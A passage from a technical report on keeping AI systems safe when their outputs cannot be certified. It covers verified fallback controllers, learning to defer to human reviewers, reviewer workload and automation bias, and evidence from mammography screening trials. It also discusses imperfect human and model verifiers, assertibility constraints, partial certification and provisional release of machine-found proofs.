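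Jäger and colleagues report that the system kept the robot safe when they injected faults, and that it protected a real robot whose AI controller had learned by imitation. In the simplest simulation, where the robot moved exactly as the safety proofs assumed, predicting one step ahead was enough. They used a more realistic simulator to find out how far ahead the module had to predict when the robot's movements differed from the equations.

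The method assumes that the robot knows the range of conditions it will face until recovery is complete. A car braking at 2.5 metres per second squared takes 8 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second, so it would need to know how slippery the next 82 metres of road were, not just the road under its wheels. The safe regions also cover only conditions that the engineers considered. If the engineers included dry and wet roads but not ice, the car would have no valid region on ice.

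### Where fallback does not work

A baseline controller can be correct and still fail because of something it shares with the AI controller. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory among the things a safety case must examine. If a crash in the AI software also stops the computer that runs the decision module, the proof about the baseline controller does not help. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware. However, separate hardware does not help if both controllers and the decision module share a wrong model, such as one that assumes a dry road when the road is wet.

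Frequent switching between controllers can also wear out motors and brakes, and a system that spends most of its time in fallback may be safe but useless. After a shift, the AI controller may trigger the fallback much more often, as the undertrained network did in the first pancreas runs. The share of time spent in fallback is therefore worth monitoring, like the certification rate. It can rise because the AI controller has become worse or because the safe region is too small for the new conditions, and these problems need different remedies.

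Two alternatives avoid a complete change of controller, but Jäger and colleagues find drawbacks in both. A *safety filter* makes the smallest change to the AI's command that keeps the system safe. The filter can turn on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region, and its calculation may not finish in time. *Blending* mixes the commands of both controllers and gives the baseline more weight as danger approaches. But mixing two sensible commands can produce a bad one. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other right, the average command steers the system straight into it.

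The greatest limitation is that many tasks have no simple verified program that can take over from the AI. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a delivery robot, and a slow sorting program can replace a fast one completely. But no comparable program can diagnose a patient when the AI cannot certify an explanation of the symptoms. A simple rule might cover a few standard cases, but a distribution shift is likely to bring others. Diagnosis also has no obvious recoverable region, because a wrong diagnosis can delay treatment without any measurement crossing a safety limit.

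A fallback may still protect part of such a task. Sha's example is a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify a patient's judgement about when to press the button, but engineers can limit the dose so that the pump is safe whatever the patient does. The same limit would prevent an overdose if an AI system chose the doses, though it wouldn't determine whether the patient needed morphine.

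In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division for robots and vehicles that use large general-purpose models. These models would interpret scenes and suggest plans, while a Simplex layer with a verified controller would enforce the safety limits that engineers can state formally. They warn that perception errors can carry over into the descriptions of the world that the formal checks use. A verified controller also can't serve as a fallback for decisions that no formal safety limit captures, including most of those in a diagnosis.

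## Deferring to a human

An AI system that can't certify a diagnosis may be able to defer to a doctor. Deferral differs from refusal because somebody still gives an answer, though that answer takes time and may be wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposes *learning to defer*, which means training models to take the delay and possible error into account. It shows that refusal is the special case of deferral in which whoever takes over has the same loss on every case.

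Real people do better on some cases than on others. In one published example, a model that detects melanoma is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. A refusal rule would pass these cases to a doctor because the model is unsure. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising such tumours, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

### Comparing the model with the person

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, count the errors of the model and the person together. Let h(x) be the model's answer, m the expert's answer and y the right one. The rule r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. The joint loss is

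L = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 1} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each case therefore counts only the error of whoever decided it. The rule with the lowest loss defers when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that particular input. Average accuracy doesn't settle the matter, since a doctor who is worse than the model overall may still be better on the case at hand.

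*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a fixed fee for consulting each expert. The best rule is then to choose the option with the lowest expected total cost. Suppose an error costs 100 euros and a review costs 10. An answer from a model with a 25% chance of being wrong has an expected cost of 25 euros. Deferring has an expected cost of 10 + 5 = 15 euros if the reviewer errs on 5% of such cases, and 10 + 20 = 30 euros if the reviewer errs on 20%, so the system should defer only to the more accurate reviewer.

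A proof gate that sends every uncertified answer to a person does not compare the reviewer's accuracy with the system's on those answers. Before the shift, the system described at the start of this report left 400 answers uncertified, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time would make 80 errors on those cases, compared with 50 from accepting every answer. After the shift, the system left 800 answers uncertified, 300 of them wrong. The same reviewer would make 160 errors, so deferral would help, provided the shift had not also made the reviewer less accurate.

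Training is harder than stating the rule, because the joint loss jumps between whole errors and gives an algorithm little to follow. Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more class that the model can choose. If p(y) is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer and p(defer) the probability it assigns to deferring, they minimise

−log p(y) − 1{m = y} × log p(defer).

The second term rewards deferral only on training cases that the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the best rule.

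Joint training also lets a small model specialise. Suppose doctors are always right about one group, which makes up 60% of patients, and right 70% of the time about the rest. A simple model trained alone is right about 80% of each group. If the doctors handle the first group and the model handles the second, overall accuracy is 92%. A model trained jointly can concentrate on the second group, and if it reaches 95% there, overall accuracy rises to 98%. However, the specialised model may be poor on the first group, which matters if the doctors are ever unavailable.

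### Deferral rules after a shift

Engineers estimate both error rates in the comparison from past cases. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, improved the estimate of the model's error by adding the disagreement among several networks to the deferral rule. For one lung condition, their method deferred 36% of patients, while a rule without this information deferred 69% at the same diagnostic performance score.

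Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested this method and another learned rule on retinal photographs from a collection of 101,442, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. Even on familiar images, the method of Liu and colleagues mostly deferred those that showed glaucoma, whether or not the model had classified them correctly. With noise added to the images, it consistently deferred ones the model had classified correctly and kept ones the model had misclassified. Some simpler rules, which defer when a measure of the model's uncertainty is high, performed better.

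Those simpler rules also have limits. None of the models acceptably classified photographs from a camera not represented in the training data, so the researchers did not compare deferral there. They tested only two learned rules and one disease, which is too little evidence to reject learned deferral in general. But a rule that has learned from old cases when to defer can clearly fail in the conditions where an operator most needs it.

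The reviewer's error rate changes too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's deferral rule takes account of the time and the reviewer's recent record. In tests with reviewers simulated from the accuracy of three real image annotators, the rule raised the whole system's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points.

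Most of that gain came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue. Withholding all feedback about the reviewer's recent answers made the result at most 0.36 points worse, although feedback mattered more when the reviewer's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. The method also assumes that the task itself stays the same. If a new disease makes both the model and the doctor less accurate, the usual fatigue pattern is little help in deciding which of them to trust. Feedback would help, but the system gets it only on cases it defers.

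### When deferrals arrive together

Distribution shift also changes how many cases the system defers to people. Suppose a system handles 300 cases an hour and defers some of them to three reviewers. If each reviewer takes an average of 10 minutes per case, together they can decide 18 an hour.

| Deferral rate | Deferred cases per hour | Reviewers' time needed | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
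| 4% | 12 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 5% | 15 | 83% | 14 minutes |
| 5.5% | 16.5 | 92% | 34 minutes |
| 6% | 18 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 40% | 120 | 667% | Grows without limit |

The waits come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times. The team struggles to keep up long before the rate reaches 40%. Going from 4% to 5.5% multiplies the wait by about eight, because reviewers no longer have enough spare time to catch up after a busy period.

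At 40%, the backlog grows by 102 cases an hour. After an eight-hour shift, the three reviewers have decided 144 cases and 816 are waiting, which would take all three another 45 hours. Keeping up would require more than 20 reviewers. If the three hurried to keep up, they would have 90 seconds per case instead of 10 minutes, and their error rate would probably change from what it was when engineers fitted the rule.

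A fixed penalty for deferring to a reviewer therefore makes sense only while reviewers have time to spare. In a busy period, each extra case also delays the others. The operator can then raise the penalty until the number of deferrals fits the team's capacity, so that reviewers see the cases where they are likely to improve most on the model. The remaining cases need some other response. If the model has to answer them, a specialised model trained jointly with its reviewers may do worse than an ordinary one.

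Many professions already have little spare capacity. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites a study in which the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries struggle to have two radiologists read every screening mammogram, as European guidelines recommend.

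### Evidence from medical screening

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, was an influential early test of deferral on medical images. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works with an existing diagnostic model that cannot be altered. CoDoC receives only the model's confidence score. From past cases with known outcomes, it estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, and it defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better. Cancers are rare, so it smooths these estimates to avoid fitting chance patterns.

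The researchers tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened in England, 414 of whom had breast cancer. They compared it with the normal procedure, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC found 68.3% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.9% of the healthy women, while the normal procedure found 67.6% and cleared 96.1%. CoDoC also cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. The paper's summary gives a 25% reduction in false positives, though these rounded rates imply a reduction closer to 20%.

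This retrospective study used opinions that clinicians had recorded while reading every mammogram, so it could not show how they would perform if they received only the ones CoDoC deferred. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as hypothetical. CoDoC also depends on the model and the clinicians making different mistakes. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives with three of five commercial AI systems, and the researchers found that no deferral strategy could have significantly improved results with the other two.

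A later trial in Spain put a similar idea into practice. Mammograms from 31,301 women went through both ordinary double reading and a procedure in which AI cleared low-risk cases without a radiologist and two radiologists, with AI support, read the rest. The trial's abstract, on the website of France's Institut national du cancer, reports that the AI procedure reduced workload by 63.6%. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that it also found more cancers.

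In Sweden's MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard double reading or to a procedure in which AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the AI procedure reduced workload by 44.3%. The false-positive rate did not rise, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

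The most important result is the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which the readers may have missed. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. With about 50,000 women in each group, that is about 78 cancers with AI and 88 without, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial is stronger evidence that the lighter workload did no harm than that it prevented these cancers.

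Results from routine use are similar. The review of over-detection reports a German study of 463,094 women in which screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, and reading work fell by a third. Neither study was randomised, so other differences may have contributed. A British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, modelled two ways of sending some cases to a single reader. One cut reading work by 44% but missed a cancer that double reading had found, and the other cut it by 37% and missed none.

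Outside breast screening, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for judging the severity of liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring, so dividing the cases between them used the strengths of both. The system cut the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74–92%, and its score fell only slightly on external data, from 0.92 to about 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The system also adapts the model to new scans at the time of use.

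There is now strong evidence that deferral works under ordinary screening conditions. But the savings depend on the AI clearing most cases, which is possible partly because over 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer. If a new scanner made ordinary mammograms look suspicious to the AI, the deferral rate could jump, as in the queue example, and the clinics, having planned their staffing around the savings, might not have enough radiologists to read the extra cases.

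### Automation bias and late handovers

A person who receives a deferred case may also see the AI's proposed answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept such answers without enough scrutiny. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. It also cites work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) on *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think for themselves, for example by having them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did.

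Automation bias can stay hidden until the inputs shift. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time when working alone, but approves the AI's answer unread in 60% of cases. When 87.5% of the uncertified answers are correct, as in the opening example, the reviewer's decisions are right 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 90% = 88.5% of the time, a drop from 90% that hardly anyone would notice. After the shift, when only 62.5% of those answers are correct, the figure falls to 73.5%, even if the reviewer's own judgement is as good as before.

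With CoDoC, clinicians read the deferred images without the AI's output, so it can't mislead them. In the Spanish and Swedish trials, radiologists had AI support, which can help them find cancers but can also mislead them. According to the liver study, seeing AI results can bias radiologists unconsciously, but there is also a risk that senior radiologists may ignore the AI and put their own judgement first.

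In a car, the person has to take over within seconds. In the earlier braking example, the car had only 0.9 seconds left before it had to brake. At 20 metres per second, a driver who needed five seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake would cover 100 metres in that time. To be safe, the car would have to ask for help at least 142 metres before the obstacle on a dry road and 182 metres on a wet one.

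Deferral also depends on how alert the driver is. Mou and colleagues cite a 2024 test-track experiment in which Figalová and colleagues measured drivers' brain activity and found more fatigue and mental underload when the car drove itself under conditional automation. The driver is therefore likely to be least alert after a long stretch in which the automation needed no help. Deferring to a driver suits problems the car can foresee, such as the end of a mapped area, while a sudden obstacle calls for an automatic fallback.

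### The reviewer as an imperfect checker

A person can review an uncertified answer in place of a checker, but without a checker's soundness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calculates what guarantee remains if the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes. In its main example, a language model has written a conference schedule that supposedly has no clashes. The organiser picks a requirement at random, for example that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the records. The organiser repeats this process, rejecting the schedule if any check fails and accepting it once enough checks have passed.

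Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer carries out correctly, and let c be a lower limit on the chance that the reviewer does carry it out correctly. Assuming the worst about every mistake, a false claim passes one check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). It passes n checks with probability at most

[1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ.

A true claim passes them all with probability at least cⁿ, if the model always supplies what the reviewer asks for. The table gives the results when q is 20% and c is 95%.

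| Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 95% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 90% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 77% |

An operator who wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones should ask for three or four checks. If fatigue reduces c to 90%, no number of checks guarantees both. Two checks could accept 7.8% of false claims, and three might accept only 73% of true ones. Asking a tired reviewer to check every case more times can therefore make the results worse.

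Weak checks create a bigger problem. If a schedule has 100 requirements and one clash, a random check has a 1% chance of finding the clash. According to the paper, a reviewer who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 checks to limit false acceptance to 5%, and almost no true claim would be sure to pass that many. A program could compare all 100 requirements almost instantly, so the organiser's time is better spent on what a program cannot check.

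Dividing a long argument into small steps can help if each step becomes much easier to check. But in experiments the paper cites, where each judge saw only one step of an argument, judgements of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The paper's own calculations use assumed values for human reliability, and no human reviewers took part. An operator can use the formulas to decide what to measure, but would still need to collect the measurements.

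### Questions beyond the reviewer's competence

A reviewer who does not understand the subject may be unable to carry out any useful check. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) studied this problem with language models as both the system under review and the reviewer. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and gives three to five claims in support. The other, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the most doubtful claim. The paper counts an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

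They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many fields. The table uses counts from the later paper on human-LLM deliberation to show how often verifiers accepted the prover's first answer unchanged. The last column applies Bayes' rule, as the earlier calculation for missing certificates did.

| Prover and verifier | Test | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance multiplies the odds of being right by |
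|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |

With the two Claude models, the verifier's acceptance was useful evidence on the first test but not on the second, Humanity's Last Exam, where 15.2% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 22.3% of the rest. The 95% interval for this gap of −7.1 percentage points runs from −13.9 to +0.1, so acceptance may have been uninformative rather than misleading. On the same questions, the stronger pair had a gap of +27.9 points, although 41% of the answers its verifier accepted were wrong. Both models differed between the pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a better verifier.

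Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the weaker verifier challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate. A human reviewer might likewise question the familiar parts of an argument and accept the unfamiliar ones. The experiment did not include people, so this remains a conjecture, but it is consistent with the fact-checkers' acceptance of convincing wrong answers.

The paper is also wrong to describe the collapse of the gap as a warning sign that needs no correct answers, because the gap is a difference in accuracy and can't be calculated without them. To find out whether reviewers can cope with a new kind of case, an operator has to test them on cases with known answers, and some of the answers they are shown must be wrong but persuasively argued. If reviewers approve right and wrong answers equally often, their approval adds only delay and a false sense of security.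 Reviewers also need to be able to say that they cannot judge a case, or the system will record their guesses as decisions.

### What a person can add

All these calculations assume that the reviewer looks at the same input as the model and gives another answer. Reviewers can often get more information. In the melanoma example, the doctor can run further tests, and Mozannar and Sontag allow for an expert with information that the model lacks. A doctor who is no better than the model at reading a photograph may still make the better decision after a biopsy. This advantage can remain after a shift that makes both of them unreliable on the original input, as long as the new test still works.

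A person can also change the contract. Suppose the software travel agent can't prove that any available booking meets the contract, because every hotel rated 7 or higher is full. It would be better for the agent to ask whether the family can travel a week later or accept a rating of 6.5 than to ask the traveller to judge the unrated hotel it ranks highest. The traveller has the authority to make either change, and the agent can then look for a booking it can prove acceptable.

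In a proof-gated system, a human reviewer can help the prover instead of replacing the checker. A mathematician might supply a missing step, or an engineer might supply a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop, and this may be enough for the prover to finish the certificate. The checker then tests the certificate as usual, so an expert's mistake can waste time but can't cause the system to accept a wrong answer. Helping the prover takes more skill than approving or rejecting an answer, and it works only if a certificate exists.

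Deferral also keeps somebody answerable for the decision. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that clinicians who use tools to sort cases are still responsible for what they miss, and that an AI system's higher average accuracy does not by itself oblige them to follow it. This gives a doctor a reason to question the system and an injured patient someone to hold to account. Holding the doctor responsible is fair only if the doctor has the time and information to disagree. A reviewer with 90 seconds per case and an AI answer already on the screen would take the blame for decisions that the system had in effect made.

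## Answering without a certificate

When reviewers have no time and no fallback exists, the operator must either withhold an uncertified answer or release it. The argument for releasing it is that it may well be right, and withholding it can also do harm. In the opening example, the system left 400 answers uncertified before the shift, and 350 of them were correct. If these were tax answers for people who couldn't afford an accountant, withholding them all would protect 50 people from a wrong answer but deny 350 people a correct one.

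Researchers sometimes release unchecked work for similar reasons. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at all ten problems in a research-level mathematics challenge, although the company acknowledges that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Readers knew that these were only attempts, specialists could check them, and a mistake would waste time but do little other harm. Release is harder to justify when the accuracy of uncertified answers is low, when recipients can't use a warning, or when nobody can reverse an error.

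### Accuracy, warnings and reversibility

Uncertified accuracy varies too much to be assumed, as the results from the arithmetic models show. In the opening example, an operator who relied on the accuracy measured before the shift would release answers with three times the expected error rate.

A warning helps only if people act differently because of it. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice about finance, medicine and AI, which produced 378 sets of ratings. Some passages had no disclaimer. Others had one in small or bold type at the end, or in a banner at the top. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and the placement of the disclaimer made no statistically significant difference to how much participants said it influenced them. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence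 in the information.

This experiment is weak evidence that warnings fail. Participants reported an average influence of 3.12 out of 5 even with no disclaimer, so the ratings can't have measured only a disclaimer's effect. Todkar suggests that people may have stopped noticing banners on AI passages, but the influence rating for those banners was 3.11, almost the same as with no disclaimer. The experiment also did not test whether warnings helped people tell right advice from wrong. These disclaimers could hardly have helped, because all those on a given subject had the same wording.

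A label that appears only on uncertified answers is more informative, but a shift can change its meaning. In the opening example, the label would appear on 40% of answers before the shift and 80% afterwards. The chance that a labelled answer was wrong would rise from 12.5% to 37.5%, but the label would look the same. People who had learned that labelled answers were usually right would probably keep trusting them, and automation bias would make this worse. A better label would show a recent error rate for uncertified answers, or "not measured" if nobody has measured it.

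The value of reversibility depends on whether someone notices the error in time. Suppose the software travel agent cannot certify a 900-euro hotel booking. If the booking turns out to be wrong, the family can cancel it for 20 euros before a deadline, but otherwise loses the full price. With a probability p that the booking is wrong and a probability d that the family notices in time, the expected loss is

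p × [20d + 900(1 − d)].

If d is 80%, the expected loss on the refundable booking is 24.50 euros when p is 12.5% and 73.50 euros when p is 37.5%. For a non-refundable booking, the figures are 112.50 and 337.50 euros. If waiting would cost the family 50 euros because room prices are rising, the refundable booking is worth making before the shift but not after it, and the non-refundable booking is not worth making at either time.

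A wrong answer can be harder to undo than a booking, because people may repeat it or act on it, and a correction may not reach all of them.

### The assertibility constraint

Jülich (2026) argues in *Upholding Epistemic Agency* that in high-stakes domains such as elections, credit and medical triage, a system should assert or deny a claim only if it supplies a certificate that others can inspect and contest. Without one, it must return "Undetermined", even if its answer is very likely to be right. This rule, the *assertibility constraint*, adapts the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer's view that a mathematical statement has no truth value until someone has proved or refuted it.

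Jülich's main example is a fictional energy minister accused of corruption over oil leases. An AI assistant scores how strongly the public record supports the accusation, from 0 to 1. The assistant may assert the accusation only if the score is at least 0.7, a threshold set by an outside authority. Because the assistant can only approximate the score, it computes an interval that contains the score and answers only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold.

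| Public record | Interval | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous allegations and leaked documents | 0.42 to 0.81 | Undetermined |
| A congressional report that the minister took payments | 0.76 to 0.84 | Asserted |
| A report and court proceedings that clear the minister | 0.12 to 0.29 | Denied |

In the first case, an ordinary assistant might calculate a single score of 0.73 and reply that corruption is likely. Jülich objects that people tend to accept fluent verdicts instead of examining the reasons, and that this weakens democratic debate even if the verdicts are well calibrated. The paper cites 2025 experiments by Lin and colleagues (a different group from the Lin and colleagues who built the safety monitor), in which brief conversations with language models changed voters' political preferences more than traditional campaign advertising did. A certificate gives journalists or the minister's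 lawyers something definite to challenge, such as a document's authenticity.

The system must give a reason for each "Undetermined":

- The public evidence is insufficient.
- The question or a source falls outside the declared scope, or the system cannot verify that it falls within it.
- The interval is too wide to settle the matter.
- The system found no certificate within its limits on time and computing power.

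The assistant in the example can also explain what might change the status, such as sworn testimony or audited contracts.

A short proof in the paper shows why two statuses are not always enough. Suppose a system answers "Asserted" or "Denied" to every question in its scope, always with a sound certificate. Running the system would then decide all those questions. No algorithm can do this for some sets of questions, such as whether arbitrary programs are safe, so a system that covers them must sometimes answer without a certificate or return "Undetermined".

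An operator cannot reduce the number of undetermined answers by lowering a confidence threshold, as they could in selective classification. They can still change the scope, the time limit or the method of checking. Jülich warns that a vendor could manipulate these settings to avoid responsibility, and wants outside auditors to be able to examine them.

The certificates prove less than the words "Asserted" and "Denied" suggest. As Jülich acknowledges, they cover the calculation of the score and the origin of the evidence, not whether the minister is guilty. For example, an interval from 0.55 to 0.65 lies wholly below the 0.7 threshold, so the rule returns "Denied" even though the evidence leans towards corruption. This means only that the evidence falls short of the threshold, but many readers would take it as a finding of innocence. A separate threshold for denial, such as 0.3, would avoid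 the problem. Jülich also allows the intervals to come from conformal prediction, in which case a shift could make the certificates false.

The main practical objection is that the constraint withholds answers when the evidence is unclear, which is often why people consult an AI system. Someone with chest pain needs to decide whether to call an ambulance, even if no certificate supports any diagnosis. Jülich replies that frequent abstention often reflects weak evidence, and that in high-stakes domains unwarranted confidence often does more harm than restraint. The system can still describe the evidence and direct the user to its sources, and institutions must decide when a case should go to a person. But Jülich concedes that frustrated users may return to models without the constraint, and that groups underrepresented in the data may receive more than their share of undetermined answers.

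If enough users leave for another model, the constraint can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose half of the 400 people with uncertified answers turn to a model that is right 70% of the time. They receive 60 wrong answers, whereas the original system would have given only 50 wrong answers to all 400 people. After the shift, 800 answers are uncertified. If half of those people turn to the other model and it is still 70% accurate, they receive 120 wrong answers, compared with 300 if the original system had answered all 800, so the constraint would reduce errors overall.

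Jülich's argument is strongest for public accusations, because an error harms someone who never agreed to the risk. It is weaker for a private question when the person asking understands the risk and bears the consequences.

### Certifying less than the whole answer

A system that cannot certify its full answer may still be able to certify a weaker claim. For example, if the arithmetic model sends the answer 53 with the wrong integers, two divisions still prove that 53 divides both 212 and 159. This is enough to simplify 159/212 to 3/4, which is correct whether or not 53 is the *greatest* common divisor. However, the wrong answer 1 would also pass this test, and dividing by 1 would leave the fraction unchanged.

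For classifiers, Jülich suggests certifying a set of leading options when the system cannot certify a single best one. Suppose a model's score lies between 4.0 and 5.0 for diagnosis A, between 3.8 and 4.6 for B, and between 1.0 and 2.2 for C. The intervals for A and B overlap, so the system cannot certify which scores higher. It can certify that both score higher than C, which may be enough if A and B require the same treatment. But this certificate covers only the model's scores, so the patient may still have C.

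Koomullil proposes the *Maximal Certifiable Residue*, a way to keep the certifiable part of a longer answer. The system divides the answer into claims, assigns each a weight, and returns the certifiable set with the greatest total weight. It also logs the claims it leaves out.

One of Koomullil's examples shows why this might help. A clinical tool reports 95% support for a recommendation, but a drug label it retrieved contradicts its claim that the patient's kidney function is within the permitted range. Suppose the answer has five weighted parts: a diagnosis (3), a choice of drug (4), the claim about kidney function (2), a dose (3) and a follow-up test (1). Removing only the contradicted claim keeps 11 of the total weight of 13, but it also keeps the recommendation of an unsuitable drug. The designer therefore has to add a rule that the drug and dose depend on the claim about kidney function.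 The system then returns only the diagnosis and the follow-up test, with a total weight of 4.

The method guarantees that the remaining claims meet the stated conditions and that no other permitted set has a greater weight, but not that the claims are true. Language models divide the answer into claims and judge whether the documents support them, so the certificate depends on those judgements. In a test with contradictions added to a public set of questions, Koomullil's check caught all of them with a false-block rate of 6.4%. A simpler method that compared text similarity had a false-block rate of at least 26.6% when it caught them all. Neither method would catch a false claim that the retrieved documents supported.

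Koomullil also proposes attaching a *Universal Assurance Card* to each response to show its level of assurance. The card gives one of four verdicts (Certified, Partial, Residue or Abstain), along with details such as the evidence, the scope and how current the information is. A separately published policy determines whether to accept, reject or downgrade a response with a given card. For example, the shortened clinical answer would have the verdict Residue. Under its policy, a hospital might reject the answer and have a pharmacist take over, while a study tool for medical students might accept it.

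A program can check that the verdict is consistent with the card's other entries, but not that those entries are true. Programs could also apply the policy automatically, so the card, unlike a disclaimer, would not depend on people noticing a warning. As of May 2026, Koomullil had specified the card but not yet compiled it as a working component, and the paper's completed examples use illustrative values. How well the card works in practice is therefore unknown.

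### Certifying an answer after its release

In *provisional release*, the system gives an uncertified answer, keeps searching for a certificate, and later confirms or withdraws the answer. This is useful when the recipient needs an answer before the prover can finish.

The longer the search for a certificate goes on without success, the more likely the answer is wrong. Suppose another day of searching certifies 250 of the 350 correct answers in the opening example and, because the soundness error is zero, none of the 50 wrong ones. One in three of the remaining 150 answers is then wrong, compared with one in eight at the start. The operator should strengthen the warning as time passes and set a date for withdrawing any answers still uncertified.

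For some difficult results, the wait for a certificate is now short. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how strongly waves can focus. The company's models found the proof on 18 October 2026 and formalized it in Lean the next day. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October, so other mathematicians never had to rely on the uncertified proof. Releasing the proof provisionally as soon as it was found would have given it to them eight days earlier, with only about one of those days uncertified.

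*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced two other results at the same time. One refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard certain computing problems are, and also had a Lean proof. The other was a proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory. Experts were still reviewing that proof, so its announcement was closer to a provisional release.

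A Lean proof can change how specialists receive a result before they have studied it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that OpenAI had correctly proved a theorem Yuen had left open in 2016, because a Lean version reportedly existed, but still needed time to digest the argument. Scientific American wrote about OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down, and said that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

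Rapid release also takes up readers' attention. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that a proof becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticised and built on it, and that nobody can do this for so many proofs at once. OpenAI partly accepts the point. It describes the manuscripts in its later release as raw research data, and it asked outside experts to organise groups to study the results.

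This objection applies most strongly to uncertified proofs, because readers must also check whether the proofs are correct. If an expert needed three working days to check each manuscript, 722 manuscripts would take 2,166 working days. A Lean proof removes most of that work, provided someone confirms that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. It does not reduce the time people need to understand the result.

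Provisional release does not work for irreversible actions. If the travel agent sends the family's passport to a stranger, searching for a certificate afterward cannot bring it back. A designer can sometimes split an action so that a reversible part happens first. For example, if the contract allows free reservations, the agent can hold a room while it looks for a proof that the full booking complies, and pay only after the checker accepts the proof. Sending the passport has no reversible first step, so the agent needs a certificate before it acts.

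### When exceptions become routine

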